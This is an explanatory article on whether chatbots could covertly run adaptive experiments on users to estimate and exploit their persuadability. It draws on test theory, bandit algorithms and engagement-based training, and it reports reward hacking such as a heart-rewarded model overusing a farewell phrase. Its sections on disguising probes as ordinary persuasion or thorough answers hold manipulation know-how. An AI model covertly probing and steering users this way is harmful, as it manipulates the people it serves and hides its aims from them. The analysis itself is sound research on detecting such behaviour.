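# Can chatbots covertly run adaptive experiments on their users to learn how persuadable they are?

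## What a covert adaptive experiment by a chatbot would be

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn to continue text from huge amounts of writing and are then trained further to hold useful conversations. Anything such a chatbot writes to a person informs or sways them, and also draws a reply that reveals something about them. In an adaptive experiment, the results so far determine the next step, as when a doctor chooses the next test based on the result of the last one. A chatbot would be running an adaptive experiment on its user if it chose some of its messages for the information in the reply, used the replies to estimate how to influence that person, and then acted on the estimate. The estimate would concern the user's persuadability, which is how far their opinions or choices move in response to attempts at influence, either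 in general or for one kind of appeal.

In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot to help her choose between two phone plans, one with 10 gigabytes of data for $25 a month and one with unlimited data for $45. She says she is on wifi most of the day and is leaning towards the cheaper plan. The chatbot explains the differences, adds that most people in her position choose unlimited, and asks whether that fits how she uses her phone. She replies that she hadn't realised that and perhaps should do the same. Later she asks whether to insure the handset, and the chatbot mentions that nearly everyone does.

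That follow-up question may have been innocent. People misjudge their data use, and her answer might have revealed a long train commute she forgot to mention. Or it may have been a small test of how she responds to social pressure, in which case she gave way and the chatbot used that in its insurance advice. The conversation fits both readings equally well, and they differ only in what the chatbot would have done if she had answered differently. Suppose she had written that she doesn't care what other people buy. If the chatbot would then have presented the insurance advice as a cost calculation, her first answer influenced the later pitch. If it would have said "nearly everyone does" regardless, it was repeating a habit rather than running an experiment.

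### Four conditions

The suspicious reading is right only if four things are all true; if any is missing, the model is doing something more familiar. The model *infers a trait*, using her answer to estimate something lasting about her (that she tends to go along with the majority) rather than a fact about the task. It *probes*, choosing the question at least partly for what her reply would reveal about her. It *tailors* later messages to that estimate in order to influence her. And it does all this *covertly*, in that nobody told her and the task she set doesn't explain it.

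A question that doesn't test for the trait is an ordinary clarifying question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells the assistant to ask clarifying questions when the user's intent is unclear and to avoid trivial ones. "How much data did you use last month?" is a good one. A rough check is whether a different answer would change which plan suits her. A different answer about her data use would, but her deference to the majority changes only which sales line works. The check is rough because some facts affect both. For example, how much she minds spending $20 bears on which plan is right for her and on how to sell her the wrong one.

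Without probing there is passive inference, in which the system works from cues the user gives anyway. The chatbot in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) argued for a position while reading its user's physiological signals, under instructions to infer a state from them and adapt its replies, and for part of the study the user didn't know. That is undisclosed tailoring, and a person might object to it just as strongly. But the chatbot asked nothing in order to find out; the body supplied the data. (Strictly, it inferred a passing state and not a lasting trait, so it falls short on that count too.)

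The same adaptation would be open personalization if the chatbot told the woman that she seems to like hearing what others chose, that it will keep mentioning their choices, and that she can switch this off. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It bans certain manipulative systems, but not personalized recommendations based on transparent algorithms and on the user's own preferences and controls, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025).

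A disclosed questionnaire works most like a covert adaptive experiment. A personality test measures a trait with questions chosen for that purpose, and a computerized adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far. But the person taking the test knows it is measuring them, and the score normally goes into a report rather than being used to persuade them. A disguised questionnaire whose results nobody used for influence would be secret profiling, which is a separate privacy problem.

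The four conditions overlap with definitions of manipulation but do not match them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. A chatbot that told every customer the same lie would meet that definition without learning anything about any of them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts competing definitions along the axes of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The four conditions do not require harm, so a covert experiment that led the user to give up smoking would still count. The AI Act's prohibition is narrower. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a prohibited technique must materially distort a person's behaviour and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant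 harm. Talking someone into paying $20 a month for data they don't need would probably not reach that threshold, even if the method were covert.

Covertness is the hardest of the four to make precise. Carroll and colleagues define it as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and note that a person can be unaware of the system's decision procedure, its training or even its existence. It is unclear which of these should count. A line in the terms of service about "personalized replies" would hardly tell the woman what the remark about other customers was for, so meaningful disclosure has to describe the particular inference and its use. Even then, a person may not notice it happening. One participant in *Sensed but Not Told*, who by then knew about the sensing, still couldn't tell during the chat how the chatbot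 was using it.

Open influence can also be harmful. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, call covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warn against relying on it too heavily, since guilt trips work even when done openly.

### Three possible experimenters

An experiment needs an experimenter, and discussions of AI "experimenting on people" tend to blur three candidates.

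One is the model itself, within a single conversation. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay fixed while the woman types. Any information it gains about her is stored in the text of the conversation, or in a memory feature if the product has one. The four conditions describe this case.

The training process can also be the experimenter. It tries out replies on many people and adjusts the model's weights to favor the replies they reward. The weights then hold mostly knowledge about people in general. If "most people choose this" wins approval during training, the finished model would say it to everybody, without having learned anything about the woman in particular. Training might also produce a longer routine that works better, in which the model mentions the majority and then presses the point or drops it depending on how the user reacts. Training would then have created an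 experimenter of the first kind.

Companies also run split tests, or A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to two versions of a product and compare what the users do. *Alquist 2.0* (2020) describes a split test of small talk in a chatbot built for a competition on Amazon's Alexa. Version A opened by asking the user's name, how they were and what their hobbies were. Version B added five more topics, including family, work, holiday plans and pets. Half the users got each version for a week, and the hypothesis was that a longer opening would lead to longer conversations. Although the questions were personal, the team was using the chatbot to compare the openings, not to learn about any particular user.

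Companies have long experimented on their users. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, distinguishes these experiments from newer systems that experiment autonomously. Microsoft's page for the related project, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), also includes semi-autonomous systems. This distinction is easy to miss. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that social media and, increasingly, generative AI constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that medical research has. That is easy to accept for split tests and for training on live feedback, but it doesn't follow that a model works out, within one chat, which appeals persuade a particular person.

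Who is responsible for the result is a separate question from who ran the experiment. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists places to look for an AI system's intention: its designers, the product or service, the user, or the foreseeable effect. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU prohibition can apply even if the provider intended no manipulation.

### How training on approval and engagement works

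A company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) summarises. The developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses using a set of reward signals, and adjust the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals can cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. How much each signal counts shapes the model's final behaviour.

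People can't rate every reply in a process that goes through so many, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings. In the classic version, paid annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply $A$ a score $r(A)$, and training fits the scores so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

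matches the annotators' choices. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a wide gap means near certainty. The chat model then trains against these scores.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used its users' reactions to train chatbot models, instead of relying on annotators, who follow guidelines and are not the product's users. The paper lists several signals a company might use: thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. The researchers chose the heart emoji, which users of the Meta AI chatbot could attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, so they assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to predict the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation.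 They then used that prediction as a reward, alongside helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. They trained three models that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then compared the three in a split test on live users, so there were two stages of experimentation, first in the training process and then by the company.

Engagement training aims for continued use instead of approval. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters. The researchers labelled a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages. When that number was one, any answer counted. They also tried two other labels, one based on whether the user pressed the button for a new reply and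 the other on star ratings. The chatbot drafted several replies each time, and the app sent the one that the resulting reward model scored highest, without changing the chatbot's weights.

Later systems combine several training signals. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a model of people's preferences supplies the main reward, and models that predict behaviour, trained on data from real users, supply the rest. The behavioural data are too noisy to serve as the main reward. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) uses a model that reads a finished conversation and predicts the probability that the user will return. It also uses signals related to the user's welfare to limit how the assistant may raise that probability.

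Besides ratings, developers use written guidelines to shape a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company also uses the text in training. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue goals of its own, including revenue for OpenAI, and illustrates the rule with a case much like the phone plans. A user on the free version, who is short of money and has modest needs, wonders about upgrading. The compliant answer compares the options and adds that the free plan may be enough, while the forbidden answer urges the upgrade. Both documents are statements of intent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company aims to optimize for the user's benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site, but acknowledges that training can inadvertently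 teach behaviour that goes against the Model Spec.

### What "implicitly" means

In these procedures, nobody instructs the model to test the user. If a chatbot learned to do so, it would be because the behaviour earned reward, and the model might contain no recognisable plan. A model experiments *implicitly* if its behaviour meets the four conditions, whether or not it has a plan or describes one.

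Work on meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks so as to adapt quickly to a new one, shows how this can come about. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, use dice as an example. Draw a loaded die at random from a collection, roll it repeatedly, and have a network predict each roll from the ones before, with a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the actual result shrinks. Then start again with another die, many times over. Nobody tells the network which die is in play. The predictor with the lowest average penalty is

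$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ is the die, $x_{<t}$ the rolls so far and $x_t$ the next one. In words: take each die's prediction, and weight it by how probable that die is given the rolls. A network that gets close to this behaves as if it kept a running estimate of which die it faces, although no step in it explicitly computes one. Put people in place of dice and replies in place of rolls, and the hidden $\theta$ could be how someone takes to social pressure.

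The argument extends from inference to probing, which requires the network to act. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) says that in decision tasks, a network that performs as well as possible automatically trades off exploring, which teaches it something, against exploiting what it already knows. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the outcome as a learner that "behaves indistinguishably" from one that infers the hidden variable and acts on it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that in small prediction and choice tasks, the trained networks resembled ideal reasoners in computational structure as well as behaviour. But those tasks were narrow, and the networks were trained specifically for them. A chatbot trained on many kinds of conversation may be far from optimal, so under the theory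 an unplanned experiment is possible but not necessarily likely.

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The same test works well for identifying the structure of an experiment. If the woman gave a different answer about other customers, the chatbot's later advice should change to match. If the chatbot had no later chance to influence her, it should ask the question less often, because the answer would no longer be useful for that purpose. Both are patterns across many conversations, and a single suspicious exchange could be chance. Carroll and colleagues likewise hesitate to call a system manipulative for something it did once while trying actions at random.

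A written plan to run such an experiment, for example in the private reasoning that some models produce before they answer, would be strong evidence of one if the model's behaviour matched the plan. The absence of a written plan would be only weak evidence against an experiment, because a system's planning may not look like planning to influence anyone's mind. A model's statement that it was testing the user doesn't show that it was, if its later messages would have been the same whatever the user replied.

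## How adaptive tests and bandit algorithms choose the next question

Two branches of statistics developed ways to choose the next question from the answers so far. Examiners and psychologists developed computerized adaptive testing to measure a person with as few questions as possible. Statisticians who allocated patients to treatments developed what are now called bandit algorithms, which aim to find the best treatment while giving as few people as possible the worse ones. A chatbot that probed its users would have to do something like one or the other, and the mathematics gives a rough idea of how much it could learn in a conversation of ordinary length.

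### Measuring a trait

Adaptive tests rest on item response theory, a statistical model that links a person's level of some trait to the probability of each answer. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, traces it to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley of the University of Edinburgh and to decades of work by F. M. Lord at the Educational Testing Service. The theory developed around exams, so its textbooks use terms like "ability" and "correct answer", but it works just as well for yes-or-no answers to a question about attitudes.

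Take the woman choosing between phone plans, and let $\theta$ (theta) stand for how readily she goes along with the majority. Nobody can observe $\theta$ directly. The usual scale puts the average person at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of people fall between −1 and 1. An item is one question, such as "Do you like to know what other customers chose?" In the two-parameter model, the probability that she says yes is

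$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve that turns a gap between two reward-model scores into a preference. The item's difficulty, $b$, is the level of the trait at which yes and no are equally likely. A question to which only very deferential people would say yes has a high $b$. The item's discrimination, $a$, sets how steeply the curve rises around $b$. With $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, a person at $\theta = 1$ says yes 82% of the time and a person at $\theta = -1$ says yes 18% of the time. With $a = 0.5$, the figures are 62% and 38%, so one answer does little to tell the two people apart. Baker labels a discrimination of 1.5 "high" and one of 0.5 "low", and the Iowa Reading Research Center (2020) uses an item with $a = 0.6$ as its example of poor discrimination.

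Fisher information puts a number on how much an answer helps. It compares how fast the probability of a yes changes with $\theta$ against how random the answer is anyway. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, give the general formula, where $P'$ is the slope of the curve:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{P'(\theta)^2}{P(\theta)\,(1 - P(\theta))}$$

In the two-parameter model the slope is $aP(1-P)$, so the formula simplifies to $I = a^2 P(1-P)$. Suppose the woman is average, at $\theta = 0$. An item with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$ gives $P = 0.5$ and information of 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56. An item with the same $a$ but $b = 2$ gives $P = 0.047$ and information of 0.10. Almost everyone at her level would say no to the second item, so we would expect her to say no too.

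An adaptive test uses this to pick its questions. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe the standard cycle, which they and Li and colleagues happen to have used to examine language models instead of people. It has a starting point, an estimate that changes after each answer, a rule for choosing the next item and a rule for stopping. For the phone customer, with items of $a = 1.5$, it would run like this:

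1. Before any answers, the best guess is the average, $\theta = 0$, with a standard error of 1. (The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in the estimate.)
2. The test picks the unused item with the most information at the current estimate. If the items discriminate equally well, that is the one with $b$ nearest 0.
3. She says yes. The test multiplies the starting bell curve by the probability of a yes at each level of $\theta$, and takes the average of the result. The estimate rises to 0.53 and the standard error falls to 0.85.
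4. The most informative item is now one with $b$ near 0.5. She says no, the estimate drops back to 0.12 and the standard error falls to 0.73.
5. The cycle repeats until the standard error is small enough or the test reaches its maximum length.

If she had said no at the third step, the next question would have had $b$ near −0.5, so two people who start with the same question can soon be answering different questions.

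### What seven turns could measure

Testers often state the precision they want as reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from the trait rather than noise. On a scale with a standard deviation of 1, Zheng and colleagues compute reliability as one minus the squared standard error, so a standard error of 0.447 corresponds to a reliability of 0.80.

There is a convenient shortcut for seeing how many items this takes. Knowing that most people are near the average is worth one unit of information, and every answer adds its own, so

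$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i I_i}$$

where $I_i$ is the information from item $i$. Seven items with $a = 1.5$, each well matched to the person, add 7 × 0.56 = 3.94. The squared standard error is then 1/4.94 = 0.20, for a reliability of about 0.80. (Baker computes the standard error from the answers alone, without the 1 in the denominator. That would give 0.50 here and a reliability of 0.75.)

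Remarks in a chat are unlikely to be such good items. If they have $a = 0.5$, each contributes at most 0.0625 to the information, so seven contribute at most 0.44 and the reliability is at most 0.30. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so an item with a third of the discrimination carries a ninth of the information, and it takes 63 such items to match seven strong ones.

| Discrimination $a$ | Most information per item | Reliability after 7 items | Items needed for reliability 0.80 |
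|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | about 7 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 64 |

The shortcut formula's prediction was fairly close for a real test. Zheng and colleagues tested 38 language models on medical questions with an average discrimination of 1.01, stopping at a standard error of 0.3. The formula predicts that this would take about 40 questions. It took about 37, or 1.3% of the bank of 2,815.

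The shortcut is a little optimistic because an item gives its maximum information only when its difficulty equals the person's true level, and the test can only match the current estimate of that level. After the first answer in the example, the shortcut gives a squared standard error of 0.64, while the exact calculation gives 0.72. A rough correction for this lowers the reliability of the seven strong items to about 0.75 and leaves that of the weak ones at about 0.30.

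The value of 0.5 for chat replies is an assumption, and the replies could be less informative than it implies. One reason is that some people will politely answer "good point, thanks" whatever they think of what other customers do. Guessing causes the same problem in exams, and testers handle it with a third parameter, $c$, the probability of a correct answer by luck alone. In one of Baker's examples, where $a = 1.5$, a $c$ of 0.2 cuts the information at $\theta = b$ from 0.56 to 0.375. If the probability of agreeing out of courtesy alone were also 0.2 in chat, seven weak replies would reach a reliability of about 0.23.

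A test also requires values for $a$ and $b$ before it starts. Those for the medical question bank came from the answers of more than 40,000 students. A chatbot has no such data for a sentence it has just made up, so it would have to rely on some sense, learned in training, of what a given reply usually indicates. And the theory assumes that answering one question changes neither the trait nor the answers to the others. A conversation that aims to persuade breaks both assumptions. Someone who has agreed twice may agree a third time just to be consistent, in which case the third yes provides almost no evidence about the trait.

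A written reply, however, gives much more information than a yes or a no. It may include reasons, hesitation, irritation or a personal story. Baker says that open answers would be better test items from a purely technical point of view, but that tests use multiple choice because open answers are hard to score reliably. Language models are much better at reading open answers than the scoring machines of 2001 were. Sixty-four turns is long for one conversation, but a product with a memory feature could spread them over several.

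### Any message can be an item

A chatbot has no fixed list of questions. What it needs is a way to compare any two messages it might send, including jokes, compliments and sales pitches, by how much the reply is likely to teach. Expected information gain does this. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, who use it to help language models ask better questions, credit the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. For a message $x$ and a reply $y$ it is

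$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y, x)]\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty: one bit for a fair coin toss, zero for something already certain. The first term is the uncertainty about $\theta$ now. The second is the uncertainty that would remain after the reply, averaged over all the replies that might come. An equivalent form is often easier to calculate:

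$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta, x)]\big]$$

This is how unpredictable the reply is now, minus how unpredictable it would still be if $\theta$ were known. The subtraction is needed because a reply can be unpredictable without being informative. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the model has to guess a famous person. The answer to "Is this person European?" is uncertain (0.97 bits) but would be nearly certain if you knew who the person was (0.17 bits), so the question is expected to provide 0.80 bits of information. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is almost as uncertain (0.89 bits), but the question is expected to provide only 0.01 bits, because even knowing that the person is Steve Irwin barely helps to answer it.

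By this measure, the first item of the adaptive test above ($a = 1.5$) provides about 0.24 bits of information, while a weak item ($a = 0.5$) provides about 0.04 bits.

A message's score is calculated the same way for statements and questions, and it depends on which unknown $\theta$ stands for. Suppose half of customers are deferential, and that 80% of them agree with the remark about most people choosing unlimited, compared with 40% of the other customers. Her reply to the remark would then provide, on average, about 0.12 bits of information about whether she is deferential. A clarifying question about her data use may reveal nothing about her deference but a great deal about which plan she needs.

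### Learning while earning

Expected information gain measures only the information a message yields, but a seller cares about the sale. Statisticians call a choice among several options with unknown payoffs a bandit problem when every try both earns something and teaches something. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the standard story, a gambler faces a row of levers and can learn what each one pays only by pulling it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) points out that the levers can also be banner ads, with a click as the payoff.

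A bandit algorithm can also choose between appeals. Say a chatbot can recommend things to a user by pointing to what other people choose (appeal A) or by setting out the costs (appeal B), and each attempt either works or fails. The chance that an appeal works on this user is unknown, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the possible values for each appeal. The standard choice is the beta distribution, Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$), which starts at Beta(1,1), where every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each success adds one to $\alpha$, and each failure adds one to $\beta$. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) explains that the mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and that the distribution narrows around it as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow.

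Suppose appeal A has worked three times and failed once, and appeal B has worked the only time it was tried. The success rate then has a Beta(4,2) distribution for A and a Beta(2,1) distribution for B. Both have a mean of 0.67, but the standard deviation is 0.18 for A and 0.24 for B. Which appeal comes next depends on the algorithm.

*A greedy rule* always takes the option with the highest mean. Here the means are tied, so it picks either. It can get stuck on a worse option. In a simulation by Russo and colleagues, the true success rates were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the greedy rule sometimes settled permanently on the worst option because that option had happened to succeed early. The rule then never tested the others, whose estimates stayed at 0.5.

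*An upper-confidence rule* ranks each option by how good it could plausibly be. One version, Bayes-UCB, takes a high percentile of each option's distribution. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a form that uses the $1 - 1/t$ point at try number $t$, so the percentile rises with each try. The next attempt on the woman would be the sixth, so the rule would use the $5/6$ point, which is 0.85 for A and 0.91 for B. It therefore picks B, the appeal with less evidence. According to the survey *Online Learning* (2018), the method matches the best long-run performance theoretically possible for success-or-failure payoffs.

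*Thompson sampling*, proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, draws one random value from each option's distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. Its chance of choosing an option therefore equals the probability that the option is best. For B, that chance is 52%. If the chatbot tries B and it fails, B's distribution becomes Beta(2,2) and the chance drops to 29%; if it works, the chance rises to 64%. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one option had succeeded 600 times in 1,000, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five. Thompson sampling would choose the first 82% of the time and the third 18%. It would practically never choose the second, even though the second and third have the same estimated success rate, because 1,000 trials leave almost no chance that the second is the best.

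If another turn is coming, B is the better choice because trying it now gives a higher expected success rate on that next turn. B has a two-in-three chance of working, which would raise its estimated success rate to 0.75. If it fails, its estimate falls to 0.50 and the chatbot goes back to A at 0.67. The expected success rate on the next turn is therefore 0.722. Starting with A instead gives 0.698, because one more result changes A's estimate less. Both options have an expected success rate of 0.67 on the present turn, so they are equally good if it is the last.

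A contextual bandit also uses information about the situation, such as that the user writes tersely and has mentioned money twice, and learns which option works in which context. It can learn mostly from other people, so it may adapt well to a particular user without having tested anything on them, which would be passive inference followed by tailoring rather than probing.

Conversations also don't fit the bandit model well because contextual bandits assume that the algorithm's current action doesn't affect the next context. Russo and colleagues treat problems without that assumption as reinforcement learning. In those problems, useful exploration may take several coordinated steps, none of which helps by itself. For example, a chatbot might ask a chatty question about her family to learn which appeal to use ten minutes later.

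### Which of the two a persuasive chatbot would resemble

An adaptive test chooses questions to gain information, while a bandit algorithm tries to maximize reward and explores only as far as that helps. These aims can conflict when the goal is to identify the best appeal by the end of an experiment, regardless of the results along the way. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the less an algorithm is guaranteed to lose during exploration, the weaker the guarantee it can give on its final choice. With enough rounds, trying every option equally often is hard to beat. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes finding the best option and maximizing reward along the way as fundamentally different problems that need different algorithms.

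A chatbot trained to persuade, or to win approval, would resemble the bandit algorithm, because its training doesn't directly reward an accurate picture of the user. It would probably have to plan further ahead than the bandit algorithms above, because upper-confidence rules and Thompson sampling only try options that might themselves be the best. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) shows how much this can hurt performance, using an example in which one action is never the best but reveals which action is.

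In a simplified version of the phone shop example, exactly one of five appeals works on any given customer, and an innocent question about the last thing she bought would reveal which. Because the question sells nothing, Thompson sampling would never choose it and would instead try the appeals one at a time, failing twice on average before finding the right one. Asking first takes one turn. With two turns left, asking guarantees one success, while guessing on both turns yields an expected 0.6. On the last turn, asking yields nothing, while a guess has a one-in-five chance of success. An algorithm that maximized expected total reward would therefore ask early and stop asking near the end.

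Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, handles such cases by weighing what an action is expected to lose against what it is expected to reveal *about the best action*. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) reports that it can do dramatically better than Thompson sampling where seeking information is useful. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a shop repeatedly recommends several products to a customer of unknown type. Thompson sampling fills each selection with products for a single type. The shop would learn much faster by offering a mixed selection, because the customer's choice would show which type she is. A chatbot could similarly mention a plan's price, popularity and convenience in one reply, which would look like a thorough answer, and then follow up on whichever the user responds to.

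The same paper shows when an algorithm that seeks only reward stops learning about a customer. If a shop can display every product at once, the customer always finds her favourite. An algorithm that also earns points for knowledge of her tastes will start hiding her favourite to find out her second choice, then her third. An algorithm that uses information only to pick the best action will keep showing everything and learn nothing more about her tastes, because knowing more wouldn't change what it does. A persuasive chatbot of this second kind would learn, perhaps badly, which appeal to use, but it wouldn't build up a personality profile.

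Even a rough estimate of a user's trait may be enough to help a chatbot choose an appeal. An estimate with a reliability of 0.30, which would be useless for a licensing exam, still puts about 69% of people on the correct side of the average if the errors follow a bell curve, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppose, with invented figures, that one appeal suits people above the average and another suits people below it, and that each works 70% of the time on those it suits and 50% on the rest. Guessing which appeal to use would succeed 60% of the time, while choosing on the basis of seven weak replies would succeed about 64% of the time.

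Four percentage points is a small gain for seven turns. If each turn replaced an attempt with a 60% chance of success, the bandit would need more than a hundred later attempts to make up the loss. Purely diagnostic questions are therefore not worthwhile for a bandit unless they displace few persuasion attempts or are unusually informative. It does better to use the attempts themselves as tests, so most of its probes would look like ordinary persuasion.

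## When a training objective would reward probing the user

The calculations so far assumed a chatbot that gains something from persuading people. Whether a real one does depends on what its training rewards. An old argument holds that training on human feedback rewards influence over the people who give it. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that training rewards covert experiments, because a system can influence people without learning anything about any of them.

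*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the argument with a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score either by predicting better or by changing its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. The paper adds that the same problem can arise wherever human feedback is used in training, because a system can satisfy people by changing what satisfies them. A chatbot that convinces the phone customer she made an excellent choice may get a thumbs-up without having helped her choose.

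A chatbot can sometimes earn more reward without knowing anything about the user. When Han and colleagues rewarded Meta's chatbot for heart emojis, the most heavily rewarded version began to overuse the phrase "bye, sending love!", and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Probing the user would increase reward only if the best reply for one person is the wrong reply for another, the chatbot can't learn which reply to use without probing, and there is time left to use what it learns.

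### A toy model

Suppose each reply earns a score between 0 and 1, which could be the chance of a thumbs-up. A plain reply earns 0.6 from everyone. A flattering reply earns 0.9 from susceptible users, who make up a fifth of the total, and 0.3 from the rest, who find it grating. (All these numbers are invented.)

Flattering every user earns an average reward of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 per turn, while plain replies earn 0.60, so a model that can't tell users apart should always reply plainly. A model that can identify susceptible users can flatter only them and earn 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. Identifying them therefore raises the average reward by 0.06 per turn.

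Now add a probe, a question whose answer reveals the type but which is slightly beside the point, so that it earns 0.5 instead of 0.6. It costs 0.1. One later turn brings back 0.06, which isn't enough, and two bring back 0.12, which is. If $s$ is the share of susceptible users and $n$ the number of later turns whose reward training credits to the probe, the probe pays when

$$n \times 0.3\,s > 0.1$$

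With 2% susceptible users instead of 20%, knowing the type is worth only 0.006 per turn and the probe needs 17 later turns.

Many training methods also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each turn of delay. Even in a conversation that never ended, a probe that loses $c$ in reward when it is made and is worth $v$ on each later turn would increase the total discounted reward only if $\gamma > c/(c+v)$. That threshold is 0.625 if 20% of users are susceptible and 0.943 if 2% are.

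If the user's first message reveals their type, the model earns 0.66 on average by targeting that type from its first reply, and asking a question would only waste a turn. This is passive inference followed by tailoring.

The calculation so far assumes a perfect probe, and errors change the result a lot. Flattery beats a plain reply only when the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If a fifth of users are susceptible and a yes-or-no probe is right 80% of the time for both types, only half the users it flags are susceptible, so flattering them gains nothing. The probe has to be more than 80% accurate to help, or more than 98% accurate if only 2% of users are susceptible. At 90% accuracy, with a fifth of users susceptible, the probe's result adds 0.03 to the reward per turn, and the probe needs four later turns instead of two to be worthwhile. A graded estimate can be less accurate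 overall and still help, because the chatbot can flatter only the few users it is most sure are susceptible.

Testing the user with flattery itself, as a bandit algorithm might, lowers the reward on the first turn by 0.18 here, and a single thumbs-up raises the probability that the user is susceptible from 20% to only 43%. So when the wrong appeal annoys people, an innocuous question can be the better probe.

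### Rewards per reply, per conversation and per month

The number of later turns that can benefit from a probe depends on how far ahead rewards are counted and on whether the model can still use the answer in those turns. The table shows the net gain from one perfect probe in the first turn of a ten-reply conversation, and in the first turn of a month with ten such conversations.

| What training credits to the probe | Later turns that count | Net gain, 20% susceptible | Net gain, 2% susceptible |
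|---|---|---|---|
| The reaction to that message only | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| The whole conversation | 9 | +0.44 | −0.05 |
| The whole month, no memory across sessions | 9 | +0.44 | −0.05 |
| The whole month, with memory | 99 | +5.84 | +0.49 |

Training that scores each reply separately never rewards a probe that lowers the current reply's score for a later benefit, and much chat training still works this way. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing chatbots for well-being, developers rely on preference labels from single sessions because these are cheap to collect, and rarely measure long-term outcomes. Such training can still teach a chatbot to tailor its replies to cues that users volunteer.

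Training with a short horizon can also produce something close to probing by accident. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that keeps the training horizon short to stop models from earning reward through multi-step schemes their developers didn't intend. This removes the incentive for such schemes, but they can still occur because the first step may earn reward on its own. For example, a warm personal question might earn a heart because people like being asked. The model can then exploit the answer in its next reply, even though it didn't ask the question to get that information.

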